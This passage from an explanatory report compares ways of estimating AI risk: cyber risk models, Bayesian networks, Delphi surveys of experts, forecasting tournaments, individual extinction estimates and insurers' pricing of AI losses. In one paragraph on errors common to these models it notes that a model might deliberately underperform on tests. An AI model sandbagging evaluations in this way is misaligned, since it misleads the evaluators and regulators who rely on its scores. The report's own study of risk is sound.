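Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the models can already help defenders compare risks and decide which to address first. Using them this way seems reasonable when the differences between scenarios are large, but less so when they are small, because the results depended so much on who or what supplied the estimates.

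### Three other approaches

SaferAI's method produces precise-looking figures from uncertain inputs. Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues proposed a coarser alternative in 2025. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, describes how it works. Assessors systematically review an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it has access to and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths from the system to possible harms, and back from harms to the system. They then assign each risk a likelihood band and a severity band, and record their assumptions.

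The likelihood of a harmful scenario is the product of three probabilities: that the AI has the capability, that someone misuses the capability if it exists, and that the misuse causes harm. With invented figures of 90%, 2% and 5%, the result is 0.09%. An assessor would report only a band, such as "between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000", which readers are less likely to mistake for a measurement. But a safeguard that halved the risk to 0.045% would leave it in the same band, so bands are a poor guide to whether modest precautions are worthwhile. The search for hazards is more systematic than SaferAI's choice of a few scenarios, though Murray and colleagues warn that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

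Regulators may care less about expected losses than about whether a risk has crossed a limit. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using Bayesian networks to assess this, with phishing as a case study. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with a table of probabilities for each effect given its causes. SaferAI also uses such networks for its calculations. The approach in *Toward Risk Thresholds* focuses less on the stages of a particular attack and more on the whole system, including defences.

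The main attraction is that new evidence changes the answer by a fixed rule. In an invented example, analysts think there is a 20% chance that a new AI model would greatly help phishers. They put the probability of losses above a legal limit at 30% if it would and 5% if it wouldn't, which makes 10% overall. They then run a test that 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones fail, and the model fails it. The probability that it would greatly help phishers rises to:

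(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 67%

The probability of exceeding the limit rises from 10% to about 22%. If regulators had agreed to order an audit at 15%, the test result would trigger one.

A standard Bayesian network can't show attackers and defenders responding to each other over time, because its arrows can't form loops. Its probability tables also grow quickly. An effect with ten possible causes, each either present or absent, needs 1,024 probabilities, and there is little data for most of them.

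All of these approaches require someone to think of the harm first. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes making this a regular part of estimating risk. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. One team would write detailed scenarios to shrink the last group. Insurance underwriters, working independently of that team, would estimate how likely each scenario was and what it would cost. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the process would repeat.

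A US terrorism insurance programme already does something similar. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive material over part of Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner and the wind direction, so insurers could work out which buildings and workers would be affected.

To turn the scenarios into a total, Carpenter and colleagues start from an insurance model called a compound Poisson process. Events occur at random at a certain average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. The expected annual loss is the rate multiplied by the average loss. Suppose that one kind of AI accident happens once every two years on average and costs an average of $10 million, for an expected loss of $5 million a year. The scenario writers then describe a disaster that has never happened, and the underwriters estimate that it would cost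 $20 billion and happen once in 200 years. That adds $100 million a year, about 95% of the new total, which an analyst who used only past events would have missed.

The figures are invented, but they show the weakness of the approach. If the underwriters had estimated that the disaster would happen once in 2,000 years, it would have added only $10 million, and nobody could check which estimate was better. Carpenter and colleagues argue that working through a detailed scenario can correct excessive fear as well as complacency, because it shows how many things would have to go wrong. But vivid details can make an unlikely event feel more likely. Separating the writers from the underwriters may reduce this effect without removing it.

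### Factors that rise and fall together

The workshop paper describes problems that affect most of these methods. Murray and other SaferAI researchers helped write it, so it is partly the modellers' own account of the shortcomings of their work.

Jackson and colleagues observe that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, and that this is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at one part of an attack is likely to be good at others. Attackers are also likely to try more often when their attempts succeed.

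In the worked example, treating the factors as independent can understate the expected damage by more than a third. Suppose AI is equally likely to give attackers no help, leaving all four factors at their baseline values, or to help them a great deal, so that 110 attackers each make eight attempts, with an 11% chance of success and $3 million in damage from each success. The average of each factor is the same as in the table's "with AI" column, so multiplying the averages gives $96 million. But the expected damage is $20 million in the first case and $290 million in the second, so the true average is $155 million.

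SaferAI's method avoids part of this error. It ties every factor to the AI's benchmark scores, and each simulation uses a single expert's ranges, so the estimates of an expert who is pessimistic about everything are kept together. But it does not model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers. Adding such links takes a lot of work, because experts would have to estimate the strength of the connection between each pair of factors, and five factors form ten pairs while ten factors form 45. Jackson and colleagues warn that these extra guesses can add more uncertainty than they remove.

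Some errors could affect every risk model at once. If an AI model scores below its true ability in tests, because the testers did not try hard enough or because it deliberately held back, all the estimates that depend on those scores will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this uncertainty could outweigh all the others in larger collections of risk models.

### Baselines, damage data and missing scenarios

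Baselines are becoming harder to estimate. SaferAI took most of its data from the two or three years before criminals widely adopted AI. Attackers are building AI into their ordinary work, often in ways outsiders can't see, so their recent attacks no longer show what they could do without it. Old baselines also go out of date, so Jackson and colleagues think controlled trials may eventually be the only way to measure uplift.

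Attacks that nobody has carried out pose a different problem. Raising a baseline of zero attackers by any percentage still gives zero, so modellers have to choose a figure without a past rate to guide them. Scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system pose the same problem, because they can't happen without AI and so have no baseline.

Analysts normally check a risk model by back-testing it, or comparing its estimates with what happened in earlier years. They can test flood models against flood records. Cyberattack records allow a much weaker test because victims hide attacks, criminals do not report failed ones, and sources disagree widely about the damage. The records also seldom mention whether AI played a part. If two sources differ fivefold on the losses from one kind of attack, analysts cannot use either to confirm or refute a risk model that predicts a 4.8-fold increase.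 Models of catastrophes have no record to be tested against, and their purpose is to help prevent such events.

Even a well-tested set of scenarios would cover only part of the danger. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may effectively give lower bounds on risk, because they count only the scenarios that someone chose to model. But an estimate can safely be treated as a lower bound only if it doesn't overstate the risk from the scenarios it includes. The Reactor Safety Study left out some causes of accidents, yet it still overstated the average risk by a factor of 12, if Science Applications was right. Missing scenarios and exaggerated ones can partly offset each other by an unknown amount.

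SaferAI does not estimate total cyber risk. Its researchers found that they had to define each scenario narrowly to make the estimates credible, which left more possible attacks uncovered. A more complete estimate would need many more scenarios, and some attacks would appear in several of them. For example, criminals who steal passwords may sell them to others who use them for ransomware, so adding up the scenarios could count the same damage twice.

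### Whether breaking the problem down helps

Someone sceptical of this method might ask experts directly how much damage a new AI model will do, rather than multiply dozens of smaller guesses. Those experts can allow for better defences, criminals flocking to profitable attacks, and routes to harm that no diagram includes. Murray and colleagues concede that splitting a question into narrow steps inevitably leaves out some real possibilities that an expert might have considered. Different experts may also picture different ways of completing the same step, so the combined estimate may not describe any attack that could actually happen.

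They reply that explicit assumptions can be checked and corrected. If two experts put the total at $20 million and $200 million, those answers don't show why they disagree. With a risk model, a critic who thinks AI will produce 60 attackers instead of 80 can change that figure and see the worked example's total fall from $96 million to $72 million. If the critic objects to the damage per attack, the critic can dispute that figure instead. The modellers can also identify which uncertain figure most affects the result and spend their research budget on it.

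Researchers can test some steps even when they can't test the estimate of total harm. SaferAI hopes to publish predictions before controlled trials begin and compare them with the results. One of its models predicts substantially more ransomware attacks per attacker once AI can solve every task in one of the benchmarks. Murray and colleagues think security companies would be able to see an increase that large. If it didn't appear, the modellers would have reason to revise their estimates.

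Such tests would be hard to interpret because AI models, attackers' methods and defences all change at the same time. An increase in attacks might have a cause other than AI, and better defences might hide a real effect. A correct prediction about common ransomware would also be little help in judging an estimate for a rare attack on a power grid. The case for explicit models is strongest for events that happen often enough to reveal errors in the estimates.

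Jackson and colleagues suggest building several risk models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. Two models might produce different estimates of annual damage but the same ranking of precautions by how much damage they would prevent. A government could act on that ranking without trusting either estimate. As with the incident databases, agreement is weaker evidence if the models share data or experts. This is a particular concern with SaferAI's simulated experts, which run on the same kind of technology whose risks they are estimating.

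More and better models of this kind would still leave out some harms. Murray and colleagues believe their method can extend from cyberattacks to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, because these risks also involve an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. They do not claim that it works for bias or for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption, which build up through many connected effects over time. For example, if thousands of firms each hire slightly fewer junior staff, there is no attack to count and no single point at which an attack succeeds.

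## Probabilities given by experts and forecasters

People who build risk models ask experts about each step towards a harm. Other researchers ask directly how likely the harm is, which lets them cover diffuse harms with no clear steps as well as catastrophes that have never happened. Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 range from 0.01% to more than 20%, partly because the researchers defined a catastrophe very differently.

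### A Delphi study of 24 risks

SaferAI's experts followed a version of the Delphi method, a form of expert elicitation, which is a structured way to get estimates from specialists. In the standard version, experts answer anonymously and give their reasons. The organisers then send everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts can revise their answers. This repeats for a set number of rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the others, and reading other people's reasons helps experts notice when they have misunderstood a question. The experts don't have to agree at the end, and agreement wouldn't prove them right.

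Alexander Saeri and colleagues used this method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the source of the 21.5% figure for dangerous capabilities mentioned at the start. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Of those experts, 214 completed all three. The 24 risks ranged from discrimination to AI-enabled weapons, and experts rated only the risks they said they knew about.

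For each risk, experts gave probabilities, adding up to 100%, for five levels of harm that might occur by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no new precautions against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five of them and was at least 5% for all 24. These are the results for the five risks that experts rated most severe:

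| Risk | Experts in the area | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | 95% confidence interval | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
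| False or misleading information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

The confidence intervals show how much the average might have changed with a different sample of similar experts. They don't account for such experts being wrong as a group. The intervals also overlap so much that the order of the five risks is uncertain. When all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, the order changed. Overreliance on AI, for example, came 20th for severity but eighth among these top concerns.

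Saeri and colleagues describe the probabilities as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, so different experts may have imagined different policies. The fall from 21.5% to 12% is therefore a rough sign of optimism about precautions in general, not a prediction of what a particular law would do.

### What counted as a catastrophe

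The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm. Catastrophic harms included more than 1 million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion, power cuts across several countries, and a global collapse of democracy. Two experts who both answered 20% may therefore have been imagining different events. The thresholds for deaths and money are equally severe only if a life is worth $100,000, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the kinds of harm at each level may not be equivalent.

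The financial scale also has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. Losses between $100 million and $10 billion counted as severe, and losses above $100 billion as catastrophic. The researchers originally set the lower limit for a catastrophe at $10 billion. They raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year, but did not extend the "severe" level to match.

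Suppose an expert thinks there is a 4% chance of losses above $100 billion and a 12% chance of losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. They would report a 4% chance of catastrophe if they rounded the middle losses down, and 16% if they rounded them up. We can't tell from the averages which way experts rounded.

The experts' probabilities also depend on whether they had in mind a single disaster or losses that build up over five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. At that rate, losses would total about $105 billion over five years, and much of that would probably happen without AI. An expert who added up all such losses could easily have given a high probability.

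The answer format may have raised the lowest figures. People asked to divide 100 points among five boxes may put a few in each, even when they think one outcome is almost impossible. One of the 24 risks was harm to AI systems themselves, which the severity scale did not include. Several experts said their ratings of this risk reflected confusion about the question, yet the average chance of catastrophe for it was above 5%.

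### Who answered, and what an average hides

Saeri and colleagues sent 826 invitations to people in their database and people other experts had suggested, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other respondents nominated themselves on a public form or came through professional networks. To qualify, experts needed two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk.

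People who chose to work on AI risk probably worry about it more than other AI specialists do, and the most worried may be the most willing to fill in a long survey three times. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that experts rated only their own areas, where their concern may be greatest.

Estimates may depend heavily on who is asked. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a much smaller survey, in which people who came to an event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% before it began. Self-selection may explain only part of the difference, because the organisers had changed the question's wording slightly and AI had improved between the two surveys.

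In both the 2023 survey and SaferAI's ransomware scenario, a minority of high answers raised the mean well above the median. The Delphi figures are also means, and Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. A mean of 21.5% could result from most experts being moderately worried or from a minority being very worried.

Journalists can also mistake an average probability for a share of respondents. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) reported in its headline that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. The experts had given an average probability of about one in five that such capabilities would lead to catastrophe.

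### Why the 24 figures give no total

It is tempting to combine the probabilities into an overall chance of catastrophe. Suppose that each of the 18 risks has a probability of exactly 10%. If they are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − 0.9^18 = 85%

If the 18 headings overlap completely, so that any catastrophe would count under all of them, the chance is 10%. The answers are consistent with either total.

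In practice, the risks overlap considerably. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Competition between developers could cause either kind of disaster, so the same event could also appear under a third heading.

The risks may also share a cause even when the disasters are separate. In an invented example, there is a 50% chance that AI improves rapidly, in which case each of the 18 risks has an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe. Otherwise, each has a 2% chance. Each risk still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 64%, compared with 85% if the risks were independent, because the catastrophes are concentrated in the futures where AI improves rapidly.

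Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and they warn readers not to infer that the experts thought it was high. If one person had given all the answers consistently, that person's probability of at least one catastrophe would be no lower than 21.5%, the largest figure for any single risk. But different groups of experts rated different risks, so even this minimum is not anyone's considered view.

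### Forecasts with a stricter definition

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies ways to improve predictions, has asked about much larger catastrophes. In 2022 it brought together 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 89 experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They made forecasts and revised them over four stages. According to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. That is about 800 million people, or 800 times the threshold in the Delphi study.

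The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same people repeatedly over three years. In September 2026, the institute also began publishing forecasts by AI models, which *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes. The table compares both with the tournament results that Hadshar and the institute published. The figures are medians, and the questions were similar but not identical.

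| Chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Experts in the tournament, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The LEAP experts' answers depended heavily on how quickly they assumed AI would improve. The median expert gave a 0.08% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow and AI is only a capable assistant by then, and a 1% chance if AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Such forecasts can also become outdated quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, within nine months, both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact.

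The AI models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models may have learned from published human forecasts, in which case their estimates are not fully independent evidence.

The Delphi study's highest figure, 21.5%, is about 70 times the LEAP experts' 0.3% for 2030, but the difference in definition could explain the gap. In the cyber insurance claims described earlier, an event ten times larger was five to seven times rarer. If AI catastrophes followed the same pattern, one with 800 times as many deaths would be roughly 110 to 280 times rarer. Dividing 21.5% by those numbers gives 0.08% to 0.2%, slightly below the LEAP estimate. Nobody knows whether AI catastrophes would follow this pattern, so the calculation shows only that the two figures do not necessarily conflict.

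Another LEAP question suggests that the two groups do disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of this by 2050 at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the general public at 35%. Both experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031, apparently assuming that it happens by 2050. If so, the experts' overall probability of it happening by 2031 is about 16%.

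The disaster in the LEAP question has the same financial threshold as a catastrophe in the Delphi study, and its death threshold is only 1/20,000 as high. It should therefore be more likely, yet the Delphi experts gave a higher probability, 21.5%, to a catastrophe from a single risk. They may have been counting the collapse of democracy or losses that build up slowly, which the LEAP question did not cover. If they were not, they were more pessimistic than the LEAP respondents.

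For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people with opposing views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 to discuss their disagreement. At the start, the worried group, all experts, put the chance at 20%. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower.

### Estimates of extinction by individuals

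The probabilities that attract the most attention often come from individuals. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that he considered the risk from current models low but worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that help build increasingly capable successors.

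Hubinger's figure is much higher than LEAP's, and definitions can't explain the gap, because he was forecasting a worse outcome over a shorter period. The LEAP experts gave a 2% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Even assuming rapid progress by 2030, their median for 2050 was only 5%. Hubinger may know more than most panellists about AI systems that outsiders haven't seen. But people who think AI is likely to kill everyone may also be more likely to choose a career in preventing it, so having such a job is not strong evidence that a person's estimate is right.

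Other well-known estimates are in the same range. The Forecasting Research Institute cites an estimate of 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which it interprets as the chance of human extinction in the next few decades. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". People who give a P(doom), or probability of doom, often leave out the deadline or don't specify whether "doom" means extinction or something less final, which makes their figures hard to compare.

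The exact question can matter even in careful surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of research on when AI might match human abilities, notes that different wordings have produced substantially different answers. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct how it reported an early result from its LEAP panel, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The question had asked panellists to predict other people's judgements rather than estimate the probability of an event.

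### How the short-term forecasts turned out

Researchers will have to wait to score forecasts for 2050, but they can already score the same people's predictions about the near future. When the Forecasting Research Institute wrote *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers.

Both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about some other technologies, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than the world got.

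Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individuals did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. The median of the whole group's forecasts was considerably more accurate, which supports using panels instead of single experts.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared each person's accuracy on the 38 questions with their views on long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others. The results therefore don't show whom to believe about 2100, and they don't support dismissing the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk because of their mistakes about AI progress.

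A later survey asked about a single year. At the start of 2025, 421 people predicted how AI would develop by December. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills | 62% | 82% |
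| OpenAI raises its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to "high" | 30% chance | Yes |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts of most test scores were good, but the forecasts of effects on the world were less reliable. A single "yes" outcome doesn't prove that 30% was a bad forecast, because events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten. But many respondents had explicitly doubted that AI could give non-experts much help with biological threats, and Epoch AI concludes that they underestimated it.

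Three-quarters of the respondents saw more than a 10% chance that AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, if it could do every job better and more cheaply than people. The survey results didn't show whether they were right to worry. Respondents who expected such AI by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 about as well as those who expected it later.

AI models have become good at forecasting short-term questions too. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters did slightly better than a team of the ten best AI systems, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, argues that researchers still need to learn how this skill declines on less conventional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. An AI model's record on short-term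 questions is therefore only weak evidence that its estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 is accurate.

Even waiting until 2030 will settle little. Suppose a reader finds two forecasters equally credible, and one gives a 0.3% chance of catastrophe by 2030 while the other gives 10%. If no catastrophe happens, the probability that the first forecaster had the better estimate rises from 50% to only:

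0.997 / (0.997 + 0.9) = 53%

The Delphi study covers many risks, but the researchers never asked for their joint probability, which they would need to judge the forecasts if no catastrophe happens by 2030. If its 18 risks of about 10% are independent, there is only a 15% chance of reaching 2030 without a catastrophe, and doing so would be evidence against the panel's estimates. If the risks overlap completely, that chance is 90%, and reaching 2030 without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence against them.

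### Whether governments should use these numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that these estimates lack a sound basis. Human extinction caused by AI is a case of the unknown odds described at the start, because there is no record of similar events to count, as insurers count car crashes, and no accepted theory to calculate from, as there is for asteroid impacts. Forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, and expressing it as a number can make it look like a measurement.

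In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor add that forecasters need questions with clear answers, which can lead them to ask about the wrong thing. One forecasting site defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Its users gave a 95% chance of parity by 2040, but passing exams doesn't show that AI can replace a professional. Narayanan and Kapoor give no probabilities for their own predictions. They want governments to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient, and they warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

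Estimates of other catastrophic risks give them some support. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard. Two groups of researchers had used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory work on influenza, and their results differed by a factor of more than 10 million.

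Beard and colleagues still think governments need numbers, because they have to decide which risks to spend money on and whether reducing one risk is worth increasing another. They complain that researchers often cite poor estimates when better ones exist. They recommend wider use of the Delphi method and similar procedures, so that estimates are made more carefully and other people can challenge the reasons behind them.

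Forecasters can avoid vagueness by defining an event, setting a deadline and waiting to see whether it happens. Harford explains that the psychologist Philip Tetlock adopted this method after noticing that experts often make predictions too imprecise for anyone to prove wrong. The method doesn't work for extinction, but the AI models' forecasts also cover smaller losses of life and money, which people can observe and which may reveal something about larger risks.

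Forecasts that depend on a condition may be more useful to a government than a single probability of doom. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert thought the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI met certain benchmarks, such as matching teams of experts on a virology test. Even officials who don't trust the 1.5% figure can check whether AI has met these benchmarks and strengthen safeguards if it has.

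Harford doubts that even an accurate number would help much. He describes a mainframe maker that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfectly accurate, but the planners had not thought seriously about whether the demand would be for mainframes, laptops or game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the chance of an AI catastrophe was 5% still wouldn't know whether to protect power grids or laboratories.

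Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, citing American guidelines for dam safety. Engineers can base estimates for dams on past failures and tests of materials. The Delphi figures average respondents' beliefs on a scale with gaps, so a figure above 10% does not mean the same thing as it would for a dam. It may still be a good reason to look at a risk more closely.

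Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Those researchers could have agreed on this policy while holding very different views of how likely harm is.

People who disagree about the odds of a catastrophe can still support the same precaution if it costs little enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and that a precaution would halve the chance of it. The expected saving is $500 billion if the chance is 10%, $15 billion if it is 0.3%, and $0.5 billion if it is 0.01%. A precaution that costs $10 billion is worthwhile at 10% or 0.3%, so someone who believes Hubinger's figure and someone who believes the LEAP panel's could both support it. One that costs $100 billion is worthwhile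 only at 10%, so they would have to settle which figure was right.

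## What insurers can and cannot price

The AI risks that insurers agree to cover, and the way they set the price, are some evidence of which harms anyone can estimate, because insurers lose money when their estimates are wrong. An insurer that underestimates how often customers will claim, or how much, pays out more than it collects, and one that overestimates loses customers to cheaper rivals. An expert who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5% has no such loss if the true figure is 0.05%.

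### Losses that arrive together

Consider an invented insurer with 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in any year. On average it pays 100 claims, or $100 million, which is $10,000 per policy. If the claims are independent, their standard deviation (the usual measure of how far results stray from the average) is:

√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10 claims, or $10 million

The insurer would almost never pay more than $130 million. But if all 10,000 customers rely on one AI model and fail together, like the 1,000 firms described at the start, the insurer faces a 1% chance each year of a $10 billion bill, even though the average is the same.

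The two cases lead to very different prices, because an insurer needs enough money to survive a bad year. Assume that investors want a 10% annual return on the capital they put at risk, and ignore running costs. If claims are independent, the insurer needs $130 million, which it can raise from about $103 million in premiums and $27 million in capital, so it charges about $10,300 per policy. If every policyholder can claim at once, it needs $10 billion, made up of $9 billion in capital and $1 billion in premiums, or $100,000 per policy. Few companies would pay $100,000 a year to cover a 1% chance of losing $1 million.

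A mixture of the two cases would be harder to detect. If each policy had a 0.9% chance of an independent claim each year, and there was a 0.1% chance each year that all of them failed together, the insurer would have a 98% chance of going 20 years without a shared failure. Its records over that time would show independent claims of about $90 million a year and no sign of the possible $10 billion loss.

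Insurers can cover hurricanes, which destroy thousands of homes at once, partly because they also sell policies in places the same storm can't reach. Spreading risk this way is harder with an AI model that companies use all over the world. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the Geneva Association of insurance company chief executives, warns that AI losses could also lead to claims on several types of insurance at the same time.

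Shared technology has already caused losses on this scale. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* that an outage involving a major technology provider in November 2025 cost an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion. Even after the outage, the highest estimate was three times the lowest.

### A survey of underwriters at Lloyd's

In 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents firms in the Lloyd's of London insurance market, asked its members for their opinions on AI losses because it had no market data on claims. Members could choose which of 65 scenarios, across ten classes of insurance, to answer. The association received 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer accepts and at what price. Only four scenarios received the six or more responses needed for analysis.

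The association rated each scenario out of five for viability (whether companies use AI in a way that could cause such a loss) and for magnitude (how much of a typical policy's limit the loss might use up). It multiplied the two ratings to get an impact score out of 25. The published percentages suggest how many people answered.

| Scenario | Likely number of answers | Viability | Magnitude | Overall impact |
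|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives a professional firm's clients wrong advice | 19 | 2.82 | 3.80 | 10.72 |
| An AI malfunction shuts down a company's systems | 8 | 3.42 | 2.87 | 9.82 |
| A self-driving car injures a passenger | 11 | 2.60 | 3.15 | 8.19 |
| Products designed or made by AI cause harm, and the company recalls them | 6 | 1.45 | 3.15 | 4.57 |

When six people answer a question, one changed answer moves the result by 17 percentage points. Respondents also disagreed more than the averages show. The association concluded that respondents did not fear losses up to the full policy limit, yet 58% of those who considered the risk of wrong professional advice thought a loss could reach that limit.

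Many respondents told the association that the questions were hard to answer. Insurers collect little information about how their customers use AI and have few claims in which AI is known to have played a part. Even so, 89% of those who answered about professional advice thought firms were managing the risk adequately. The basis for that confidence is unclear, especially as a third did not know whether firms tested their AI properly.

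The magnitude rating describes a single loss on a single policy. A shutdown that used up 15% of one policy's limit would count as small, but if the same AI model shut down 10,000 customers at once, the total could bankrupt an insurer. The survey did not cover simultaneous losses. The association describes the ratings as opinions, not actuarial calculations.

*LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026), a press release from the Lloyd's Market Association, reports that 86% of responses across all the scenarios predicted wider use of AI within two to three years. The association's head of technical underwriting said that concern was moderate but that members clearly expected exposures to grow.

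### Nine tests of whether a risk is insurable

Jia and colleagues assess generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, against nine criteria that Baruch Berliner published in 1982. Insurers use such criteria to judge whether they can cover a risk.

| Criterion | What an insurer needs | The difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | One flaw can produce the same error repeatedly |
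| Maximum loss | A worst case it can afford | Faulty code could disrupt services across an economy |
| Average loss | A predictable typical cost | Losses vary widely, and there is little history |
| Frequency | Enough similar losses to learn from | Records are few, and uses differ too much to group together |
| Information | Knowledge of the customer's risk | Insurers struggle to check how customers run their AI |
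| Premium | A price that covers costs and that customers will pay | An extra charge for uncertainty may deter small firms |
| Limits | Enough cover to be worth buying | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Some AI content is harmful or discriminatory |
| Law | Clear rules on who is liable | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing |

Jia and colleagues find all of the most serious problems in the first five criteria, which concern the data and calculations behind a price. They acknowledge that such judgements are subjective and that others might rate some criteria differently.

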